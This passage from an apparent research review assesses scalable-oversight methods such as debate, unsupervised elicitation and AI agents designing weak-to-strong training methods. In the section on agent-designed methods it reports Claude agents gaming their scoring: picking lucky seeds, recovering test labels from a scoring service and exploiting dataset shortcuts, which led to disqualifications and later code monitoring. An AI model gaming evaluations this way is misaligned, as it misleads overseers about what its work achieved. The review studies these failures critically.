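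Finding those peaks required gold labels. Someone without them would lose less accuracy by stopping at the wrong time with debate than without a critic, because accuracy with debate stayed near its peak as training continued, while accuracy without a critic fell.

### People and models as judges of factual claims

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used human judges and no hidden source text. Judges and debaters saw the same two rival statements about a little-known development in science or technology. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it supported exploratory research and then lost interest. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, whose advantage was general knowledge and skill.

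The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. In the main debate condition, people chose a statement, read a three-round debate, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When small groups voted after reading debates, with confident votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The 16-point rise to 57.6% is less impressive than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so 57.6% can't be distinguished from guessing. The group also started below 50%, and people who were guessing would tend to move back toward 50% on a second attempt. A control group that answered twice without reading anything would show how much of the rise came from this effect.

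Carro and colleagues don't report how often Opus 4.5 would have picked the true statement by itself, so there is no helper-alone baseline. They argue that picking the true statement isn't the only ability that matters, since a debater may have to defend a false statement persuasively. But the five commercial models they chose as weaker judges picked the true statement 85% to 93% of the time with no debate. Opus 4.5 would probably have done at least as well, and far better than the people who read its arguments.

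The results for AI judges are more mixed than the title suggests. Debate significantly raised GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, just short of significance, and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Accuracy didn't change significantly for the other three commercial models. When the researchers instructed model judges to hold true or false beliefs about the topic, debate significantly improved GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though some judges may just have been following the instruction.

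This is weak evidence that people are better judges than models, because most of the models already knew the answers and had little room to improve, while the people knew little about the topics. A fair comparison would match people and models on accuracy before the debate.

### Letting the strong models settle it

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a cooperative alternative to debate. Two strong models answer a question separately. If they disagree, they spend up to five turns looking for the crux, the specific premise or step on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. The weak judge sees the question and the whole discussion, then answers. In the debate condition, each model must keep its first answer.

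The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The strong models were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Jiang and colleagues used 620 questions from three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions and averaged the results:

| Who answers, and with what help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate consultants | 57.0% |
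| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate strong model alone | 64.6% |

Jiang and colleagues used gold labels to select the questions, keeping only those where exactly one of the two strong models was right. This selection requires an answer key, because disagreement between two models doesn't show that either is right. Since one of the two answers is always correct, picking between them at random would score 50%. Debate's 49.2% is therefore no better than chance, even though it is 30 points above the judge alone.

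Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the judge contributed very little to that result. The strong models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% accuracy is essentially how often two strong models persuade each other of the right answer. Always trusting the more accurate model would have scored slightly higher, though choosing that model also requires gold labels, perhaps from easier questions.

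Jiang and colleagues assume that the strong models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that both methods are vulnerable to dishonest models. If both models agreed on a false answer, these judges would almost certainly accept it. In another test with one pair of strong models, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution when the judge was more capable.

### Verdict

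Elasky and colleagues studied five pairings, and the claim that a critic helps a fully informed judge more than one-sided defense holds up on two of them. It also holds on a third, the larger Qwen pairing, but with a reduced effect. It fails on the other two, where the results rule out a gain of more than about 4 points.

With the larger Qwen pairing, the weak judge did not improve on the critic's own verdict. It scored slightly lower, and 976 problems are enough to detect an advantage of a few points. The puzzles had too few questions to test whether the judge improves on the critic. Disagreement resolution beats debate with weak judges, but this isn't evidence of weak supervision, because the judge almost never overruled the strong models.

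Nobody has yet tested the claim that people correct their judgments through debate, because that requires a control group that answers twice without seeing a debate. The 2026 training study found that a weak judge can restrain a critic that benefits from misleading it, on mathematics problems and with a strict word limit. Nobody has shown this for questions without a checkable answer.

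## Eliciting answers without labels

In several of the debates in the previous section, the weak judge added little to what the stronger models already knew. Unsupervised elicitation removes the supervisor. Researchers give a pretrained model a set of questions without answers and look for a procedure that makes it label them correctly. These methods are presented as needing no labels, so using gold labels for anything other than scoring the finished result counts as outside help.

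When there is no weak supervisor, researchers usually measure progress against the model's zero-shot accuracy, which is its accuracy with no examples in the prompt.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It searches for a set of labels that fit together in the model's own judgment, and scores each candidate set as

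score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions).

The first term is mutual predictability. For each example, the researchers put all the other labeled examples in the prompt and measure the probability that the model assigns to that example's label. If the labels mark correct sums as true and wrong sums as false, the model can pick up the pattern and predict each label confidently, but it can't do this if the labels are random. Labeling everything true would also make the labels predictable, so the second term penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same math problem as true. The weight α started at 50, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to speed up the search, without using gold labels.

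There are far too many possible label sets to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an old one, and assigns the label that the model finds likeliest given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it switches to whichever consistent pair of labels scores higher.
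4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 6% chance at the hundredth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

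The researchers then fine-tune the same model on the finished labels, or put them in a prompt as examples. To train a chatbot, they train a reward model on the labels, which supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning.

### What ICM achieved

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The models had to judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), pick the better of two chatbot replies (Alpaca), and identify which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives accuracy in percent.

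| Task | Gold labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (one human label per pair) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The GPT-4o column is a useful control because it gives the results when a separate, heavily trained chat model openly supplies the labels. ICM did better on all four tasks.

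The gender task simulates supervising a model that outperforms people. Five hired annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, while ICM reached about 80%. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't judge poems by whether they mention the sun. A method without labels can only find a concept that the model already has and associates with the task.

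The first version of the paper, from June 2025, also reported that a Claude 3.5 Haiku chatbot trained with ICM's labels beat one trained with human labels. A later revision used Claude 4 Sonnet, and the two chatbots tied on average. The ICM chatbot did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

The researchers thought their results looked too good, so they reran the search on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. These checks rule out accidental training on the labels, but gold information could still have entered through the way the researchers built the datasets.

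### Contrast-consistent search

An older method reads answers from inside the model instead of from its output. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, a year before the OpenAI study that has the same first author. They completed each question once with "yes" and once with "no" and recorded the model's internal activations for both versions. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true. For each question, training minimizes

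[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first part of the loss is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels.

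However, the loss has no term for truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. If h is any property that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe that outputs p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h makes both parts of the loss zero.

This also happened in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of half of a set of movie reviews and "Shed" to the other half, many CCS probes learned to tell those words apart, and accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. When the researchers inserted the opinion of a character, Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

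### Choosing the prompt, the layer and the sign

Someone who uses such a probe has to choose a prompt, a layer of the network to read from, and which end of the probe's scale means "true". They could use gold labels to make any of these choices.

Farquhar and colleagues tried three reasonable prompts on TruthfulQA with a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was poor with the default wording and better with an instruction to interpret each question literally. They point out that there is no principled way to know in advance which prompt is best. As with the few-shot prompts discussed earlier, choosing the best one requires labels. Burns and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by averaging over about nine prompts per dataset, although one of their side experiments trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy.

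Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) disclose the other two choices in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They read activations from the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified GSM8K, and they chose each unsupervised probe's sign to maximize its AUROC.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.5. Reversing the sign of a probe's scores changes its AUROC from A to 1 − A, so choosing the better sign means reporting the larger of the two.

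This is the single bit from the answer key, described earlier, that can swap a method's true and false groups. If a probe's AUROC is 0.8 in half of its runs and 0.2 in the rest, a free choice of sign raises the average from 0.5 to 0.8. The choice adds much less when a probe's scores are unrelated to truth. It would raise that probe's average from 0.5 to about 0.55 on 50 true and 50 false statements, and to about 0.51 on 500 of each. Canavan and colleagues don't report how much the choice raised AUROC in their experiments.

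If the probe is accurate, a few gold labels are usually enough to determine its sign, meaning which end stands for "true". With a probe that is right 80% of the time, the majority verdict of five randomly chosen labels gives the correct sign in about 94% of cases. At 60% accuracy, this falls to 68%. The labels could come from easier questions, which would meet the test for legitimate help, provided the sign stays the same on harder ones. Burns and colleagues also took the better sign on the test set, but they describe a way to find it without labels. If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one must be true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false, and the end where the probe puts that claim is the false one. They propose this only in principle, and it relies on the model handling "and" correctly.

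Researchers can also choose a layer without labels. For models with two sets of activations, Burns and colleagues used the set that generally gave the lower CCS loss. This method may select a worse layer than choosing with gold labels, and the reported accuracy should reflect any resulting drop.

ICM largely avoids the problem of sign because its labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has already learned. When Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS, they gave CCS the best layer and the better sign. CCS still scored only 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. ICM's lead of 10 to 28 points is more convincing because CCS had this help.

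### Information in a balanced dataset

Researchers also use gold labels when they assemble the questions. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct half the time. Shifting the cutoff so that half of the model's answers fell on each side raised average zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, but someone with only unlabeled questions would not know that half was the right share.

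CCS depends on the balance of true and false claims in another way. Before training the probe, it subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "no" versions. This removes the difference between the two words. But if every claim in the dataset is false, every "yes" version is false and every "no" version is true, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between truth and falsehood.

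Filtering can reveal even more. Canavan and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each GSM8K question, and in some experiments the model compared the two directly. Suppose a model judges single solutions with 70% accuracy, and its scores for right and wrong solutions follow bell curves of equal width. If exactly one of two solutions is right, choosing the one with the higher score will be correct about 77% of the time. The gender task is also paired this way, with one post by a man and one by a woman in each pair.

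The ICM experiments on TruthfulQA used gold labels in the search itself. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, explain that the consistency rule came from the answer key. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if their gold labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the dataset offers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all marked false. Under the rule, the search had to label all four true or all four false, so a model that was sure Rome was wrong could label the other three correctly without judging them separately.

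Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency rule made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, so the leak probably doesn't account for most of the gain. But the leak may explain why ICM's lead over GPT-4o's labels was 9 points on this dataset and under 3 on the others. The rules for GSM8K and Alpaca don't need gold labels, since anyone can see that two numbers differ or that two replies can't each be better than the other.

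### Random labels and bootstrapping

Shrivastava and colleagues asked how much of ICM's success simpler methods could reproduce. Their simplest method prompts the model with a few randomly labeled examples. The labels contain no information about the right answers, but the examples show the model what the task looks like and which words to answer with.

In bootstrapping, the model first answers some questions zero-shot. Eight of its answers, half true and half false, become the examples in a prompt for labeling new questions, and those labels go into a longer prompt for the next round. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried making the labels consistent between rounds. For GSM8K, they marked the highest-scoring solution to each problem as true, along with any others that reached the same number, and marked the rest as false.

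For each method, the table gives the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's zero-shot accuracy and the result with gold labels. The ranges cover GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

| Source of labels | Used in a prompt | Used for repeated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

A supervisor that labels at random can appear to recover more than half of the gap, though the effect depends on the task. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label scored within a point of gold examples. On GSM8K, random labels leveled off at about 61%, while gold labels reached 68%. On the gender task, the model did worse with random labels than when asked directly, but one round of bootstrapping matched gold examples. Any study that credits a weak supervisor with drawing out a strong model's knowledge should include a random-label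 arm, because some of the gain may come from showing the model the format.

Part of the original gap was also due to a stray space at the end of the ICM prompts. Llama models rarely see text that ends in a space unless a number comes next, so they tended to continue the prompts with numbers. This error was visible in the model's output, so fixing it required no gold labels. In Shrivastava and colleagues' runs of the gender task, zero-shot accuracy was about 75%, compared with about 65% in the ICM paper. They suspect that prompt format explains part of the difference. At 75%, the model is 15 points more accurate than the annotators without ICM.

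These findings also weaken one of Wen and colleagues' arguments against pretraining leakage, that the Llama models probably hadn't memorized the benchmarks because their zero-shot accuracy was close to chance. A faulty prompt can hide knowledge that a few randomly labeled examples bring out. The strongest of their three other arguments is that the data for the Claude chatbot was not in the model's pretraining text.

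When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official ICM code, they couldn't reproduce the published results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. The original team confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers reported similar trouble. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't report the peak as their result, which would have added 29 points on Alpaca, because finding it requires gold labels.

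The simple methods also have limits. When the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained roughly 10 points. The label-free methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell to nearly chance. Shrivastava and colleagues think large training runs teach the model something new instead of only eliciting what it knows. Nobody has tested ICM with that much data.

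A researcher who mentored this work wrote in a comment on the online announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that the follow-ups had left them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Bootstrapping may still increase mutual predictability indirectly, because each new label depends on earlier ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats both methods, and debate, as ways of making a model's behavior more coherent. It calls the coherence step unsupervised but the full training pipeline semi-supervised.

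### Tests on less convenient data

Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack the features that usually make elicitation easier, and tested a range of prompts and probes on them, including bootstrapping and CCS but not ICM. They also trained probes on an easy labeled task (comparing the sizes of numbers) and tested whether these would work on harder questions.

**Salient features other than truth.** The researchers added a professor's opinion to each GSM8K question, and the opinion favored the right or the wrong solution at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the researchers changed the punctuation of one solution, and less than 2 when they changed its tense. For a set of political statements, the prompt asked whether each one was factually correct, but nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better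 than their accuracy. Only ensembles of many probes from principal component analysis avoided this, but not on another dataset.

**Unbalanced data.** On GSM8K, CCS did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers, but clearly worse when every solution was right. The second dataset contained sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. No other method exceeded 0.75. Results were poor even with balanced data, and Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to distracting features such as answer length.

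The command dataset also leaks information about its labels. According to an appendix, 58% of the safe sequences included at least one command written by a weaker model, while none of the malicious ones did. A detector that only recognized the weaker model's commands would have an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79, higher than almost every method scored. There is no evidence that any method used this clue, but it makes the 0.87 harder to interpret.

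The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments that have no definite answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics solutions and middling scores to the value judgments. The researchers measured the share of the total variance in scores that came from within the mathematics half. This share is near 100% for an ideal method and 50% if both halves have the same distribution of scores. Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but no method that worked without labels from the mixed dataset reached a 60% share. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

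The layer and sign choices mostly strengthen these negative findings, because they helped the probes, which still did badly. However, the researchers picked the layer for its score on unmodified GSM8K, which may have inflated the baseline and exaggerated the drop after adding the professor. This can't explain the failures of methods that only use prompts, since they have no layer to choose.

Combining probes, or mixing label-free training with easy labeled examples, sometimes helped, but not reliably. In a reply below Shrivastava and colleagues' post, a commenter who is apparently one of them wrote that they would be "pretty excited" about a technique that solved 90% of the problem on stress tests, including new ones built by other people.

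### Verdict

On GSM8K and Alpaca, simple bootstrapping nearly matched training on about 2,000 gold labels, using consistency rules that need no answer key. The claim that a model can do this without gold labels therefore still holds on those two datasets. It covers only balanced datasets in which every question has an answer and truth is the most prominent feature. The claim is untested on TruthfulQA, because the consistency rule there came from the gold labels.

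ICM's advantage over simpler methods is also untested. Nobody outside the original team has published a successful run with the official code, and bootstrapping came close to the reported scores with a small fraction of the compute. The model did beat human annotators on the gender task, but ICM's lead over zero-shot answers there shrinks from about 15 points to about 5 when the higher zero-shot score is used.

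CCS beat zero-shot answers by 4 points on average, but this lead has not been tested without labels, because test-set labels were used to choose which of its two outputs meant "true". A few labels from an easier task could be used for this instead. The broader claim that CCS finds what the model knows fails whenever the data contain something more prominent than the truth. People who can't check the answers may not notice when this happens.

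## AI agents that search for weak-to-strong methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents, rather than people, designed methods for training a strong student using only a weak supervisor's labels. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent a week on the problem.

Outside help could have influenced this result in two ways. The agents that designed the training method were far more capable than both the supervisor and the student. They also received a score based on gold labels for everything they submitted.

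### The search

Wen and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel. The supervisor was a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was a pretrained model with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Each agent had an isolated workspace, but all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. Each was given a different, vague starting point, such as interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents then proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and decided what to try next.

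The search took five days and 800 agent-hours, and cost about $18,000. In a separate run, where the agents were not given different starting points, they soon converged on a few ideas such as self-training. Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score.

The human score came from two of the study's authors, who spent seven days tuning four published approaches. Two of these trained the student on weak labels, either all of them or only the confident ones. The third was unsupervised elicitation, and the fourth used reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques for the weak model. The agents were free to invent new methods, and if both people worked eight hours on each of the seven days, they had about a seventh of the agents' hours. The agents clearly beat a week of human tuning, but we don't know how people would have done with the same time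 and freedom.

Wen and colleagues also ran a zero-shot baseline with a prompt that Anthropic had already optimized for its own pretrained models, probably using labels for some task. The optimized prompt strengthens the baseline, which makes the agents' lead look smaller. But the agents had the code for the baselines, so they may have used the prompt in their own methods too. That would be acceptable under the rule about tuning on other tasks, provided nobody had optimized the prompt on the preference data used here.

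### How the posterior-label method works

The study describes five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The posterior-label method, which scored 0.78, estimates how reliable each example's weak label is, then combines that label with the strong model's prediction.

The method starts with the strong model before any fine-tuning. A program shows the model each pair of replies, A and B, using several wordings of the prompt and both orders of the replies. Each time, it records how much more likely A is than B according to the model. Three wordings and two orders, for example, give six readings. Together, the readings give a prior, which is the probability p that A is better before taking the weak label into account.

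The method then estimates two rates for the supervisor: t, the probability that it picks A when A is better, and f, the probability that it picks A when B is better. Both rates vary between examples, depending on the supervisor's confidence, the average reading from the strong model, how much the readings differ, and whether they agree with the weak label. For each example, the supervisor should pick A with probability pt + (1 − p)f. The method looks for the rates that make the observed weak labels most probable, so it needs no gold labels to estimate them.

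Bayes' rule combines the two sources. If the supervisor picked B, the probability that A is better is

p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The table works this out for four invented cases.

| Strong model's estimate that A is better | Supervisor's rates on this example | Probability that A is better after the supervisor picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Reliable (t = 0.9, f = 0.1) | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | Unreliable (t = 0.55, f = 0.45) | 0.77 |
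| 0.5 | Reliable (t = 0.9, f = 0.1) | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | Unreliable (t = 0.55, f = 0.45) | 0.45 |

The supervisor's label can overturn the strong model's prediction if the supervisor is reliable, but barely changes it otherwise. When the strong model rates the answers as equally likely, as in the last two rows, the formula returns the supervisor's label with an allowance for error.

The method sharpens the confident probabilities, softens the uncertain ones, and trains the student on the result instead of on the weak labels. The trained student's predictions should be more accurate than the original model's, so the method uses them to re-estimate the supervisor's rates, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats the cycle once more. Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation–maximization.

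None of these steps uses a gold label, but an agent still had to decide how many prompts to use, what the error rates should depend on and how many rounds to run. It could make each decision by watching the score.

The method that scored 0.93 builds on contrast-consistent search. It picks the layer with the lowest loss and the probe sign that agrees with most of the weak labels, so neither choice requires an answer key. It also averages the predictions of 16 trained students and shows each test pair in both orders.

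Averaging would probably also help a student trained on gold labels. If the ceiling came from a single ordinary training run, some of the 0.93 comes from averaging rather than better use of weak labels. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 78.6%, the PGR is 0.93. If the same averaging raised the ceiling to 82%, the PGR would fall to 18.6/22, or about 0.85.

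### What the agents learned from the scores

The agents had no labels in their workspaces, but they could submit an unlimited number of prediction sets, and a scoring service returned a PGR for each one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially made the test set a validation set.

One consequence was seed picking. A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, used the one that scored best to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Picking a lucky seed once would only inflate the reported score, but here the chosen model also trained its successors, so the gold labels behind the scores influenced what later models learned.

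The agents also recovered some of the test labels from the scoring service.

Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup, and argues that such hacks don't invalidate the results. Disqualification can remove gaming that someone notices, but ordinary research on this setup also uses the answer key, because each score affects what an agent tries next. Nine agents worked this way for 800 hours and shared their findings with one another.

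Luck alone probably doesn't explain the gain. On 500 questions with a 20-point gap, picking the luckiest of 10,000 equally good runs would add about 0.37 to PGR, half of the agents' lead over the human baseline. This estimate doesn't account for agents using each score to adjust their next attempt.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) contains a clear example of adaptation to the data. A coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from the model's results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and tried 34 methods. Its prediction error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while its error on a seventh, withheld model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. However, overfitting is very easy with only six models and should be harder with a large test set.

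Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only when the cap was around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. With looser caps, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks came back. It would be simpler to let the agents use the scoring service freely and then score the winning method on a sealed test set.

### Why the out-of-distribution test missed shortcuts

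Some of the test data came from different sources than the training data, which should make it harder to succeed with a trick that works on only one dataset. For chat, the student trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also included RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Wen and colleagues similarly built two other tasks, where models judge whether solutions to math or programming problems are correct.

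In mathematics, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. In programming, where several language models had written the solutions, the agents worked out how to group the solutions by model and which groups contained more correct ones. Neither shortcut uses the weak supervisor or the student's knowledge of the task.

Counting answers doesn't require gold labels, but it measures agreement among the models that wrote the solutions. If some of those models are better at mathematics than the student, they are helpers, and the PGR attributed to weak supervision partly reflects their ability. A fair test would report majority voting as a separate baseline.

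An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new data. Suppose two models each write half of the solutions to some programming problems, and 75% of the first model's solutions are correct but only 25% of the second's. Someone who can recognize which model wrote a solution can label all of the first model's solutions correct and all of the second's incorrect, and be right 75% of the time without checking the code. Now suppose the test moves to harder problems, and each model again writes half of the solutions. If 70% of the first model's solutions and 30% of the second's are correct, the same shortcut still gives 70% accuracy.

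The programming test worked much like this. Both parts came from the TACO collection of problems but differed in difficulty. Wen and colleagues confirm that high-scoring ideas that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also worked on the out-of-distribution questions. Changing who wrote the solutions would have tested the authorship shortcut better than making the problems harder.

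The chat data is more convincing here because its two parts come from different sources. But the agents' scores included the out-of-distribution part, so it was no longer unseen by the time they finished.

### Transfer to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Because of these shortcuts, Wen and colleagues ran the main search on chat and reserved mathematics and programming for transfer tests. They applied two of the agents' methods to these new tasks and allowed retuning of the settings, but no adding or removing of components.

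The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. This second method relies heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, and the student was much worse at judging code than mathematics.

This is the best evidence that the search found more than quirks of the chat test set, since memorizing those wouldn't help with judging mathematics solutions. Retuning weakens the evidence, because any gold labels that guided it would again count as outside help. In the earlier example with 20 settings and 500 questions, luck added about 0.18. That is small next to 0.94, but it would be a large part of the best method's lead on programming.

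Nobody could add a majority vote to the methods, but a student trained to find a consistent pattern could still learn to recognize authors instead of correct code. Contrast-consistent search similarly learned to detect the word "Banana". Researchers could check for this by measuring the student's accuracy separately on each author's solutions, where a student that only recognizes authors would do no better than guessing.

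Wen and colleagues also tried the posterior-label method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which replies people find helpful. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points, within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls the posterior-label method the agents' most effective, but its PGR of 0.78 was well below the top score of 0.97.

Wen and colleagues found that the method failed because the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. As the formula above shows, a strong model that gives each reply about a 50% chance adds nothing to the weak label. They suspect that they didn't elicit the model's preferences properly, since they only asked it to choose A or B with a single token. They didn't try letting it reason first. They may well be right, but a method that depends on finding the right way to ask is less useful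 when there are no labels to show which way is right.

### When a stronger designer is legitimate

Claude Opus 4.6 can be involved in a weak-to-strong experiment without spoiling it, even though it is vastly more capable than a 4-billion-parameter student. Every experiment of this kind has a designer who could do the task better than the weak supervisor. The researchers who designed OpenAI's methods in 2023, for example, were far more capable than a GPT-2-level supervisor. A designer's ability becomes a problem when the designer uses it to supply answers, or judgments about individual examples, that the supervisor couldn't have given.

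The posterior-label method seems to meet this standard, because it is a general procedure that a person can read and Claude doesn't label or filter anything when it runs. A short description also limits how much a method can carry over from the test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses a proposal by Arora and Zhang to estimate overfitting from the amount of information needed to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but hasn't seen anything leaked from the test set. A page of instructions can't hold hundreds of test answers, although even one bit can matter a great deal, as with the sign of a probe. A model selected through generations of seed picking would need a longer description, because it would have to include each choice made with the scores.

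The analogy with future supervision fits less well, because Claude would represent a system more capable than both the superhuman model and the people supervising it. People could rely on that system only to the extent that they could inspect its method or test the method's results.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They worry about tasks that are hard to supervise, where people may not notice the agents' mistakes. Wen and colleagues say their agents' methods are still understandable, and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect checking to become harder if researchers continue to optimize only for the score.

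The search also needed a score, and it used PGR. Jan Leike, one of the study's authors, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that PGR makes progress on weak-to-strong generalization measurable, so it can be automated. Calculating PGR requires gold labels, so such a search can run only on tasks that people can already grade, and the settings must then stay fixed on tasks that people can't grade. The researchers retuned the settings for the transfer tests, so those tests didn't meet this condition.

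Agents' success on tasks with a score is weak evidence of how well they would design methods without one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) classify the April study among tasks with automatic scoring. To test agents without automatic scoring, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents handled the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both submissions. The sample was tiny and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, but a second model reproduced most of the same failures on one of the papers.

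### Stricter holdouts in later studies

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used similar agents in teams of five, now based on Claude Opus 4.8. The teams trained small public models to reduce one kind of bad behavior at a time. The ten kinds included deception, sycophancy and following malicious instructions hidden in a document. The study had no weak supervisor, so it did not repeat the April experiment, but it fixed several weaknesses in that experiment's scoring.

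Anthropic says it monitored the agents because it had earlier found that Claude could obtain test labels and cherry-pick results. This time the agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and never saw the test examples. A monitoring model read their code before each run and rejected any method that used benchmark data or took training data from the agents themselves, another frontier model or any larger model. The stronger model designing the method could therefore choose the training procedure, but couldn't act as a hidden teacher.

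Chen and colleagues also separated the data used for searching, choosing and testing:

- The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each kind of behavior.
- The researchers used another benchmark, which they never showed to the agents, to choose among the leading methods.
- They tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and a judge model scores the conversation. Petri had no role in choosing the method.

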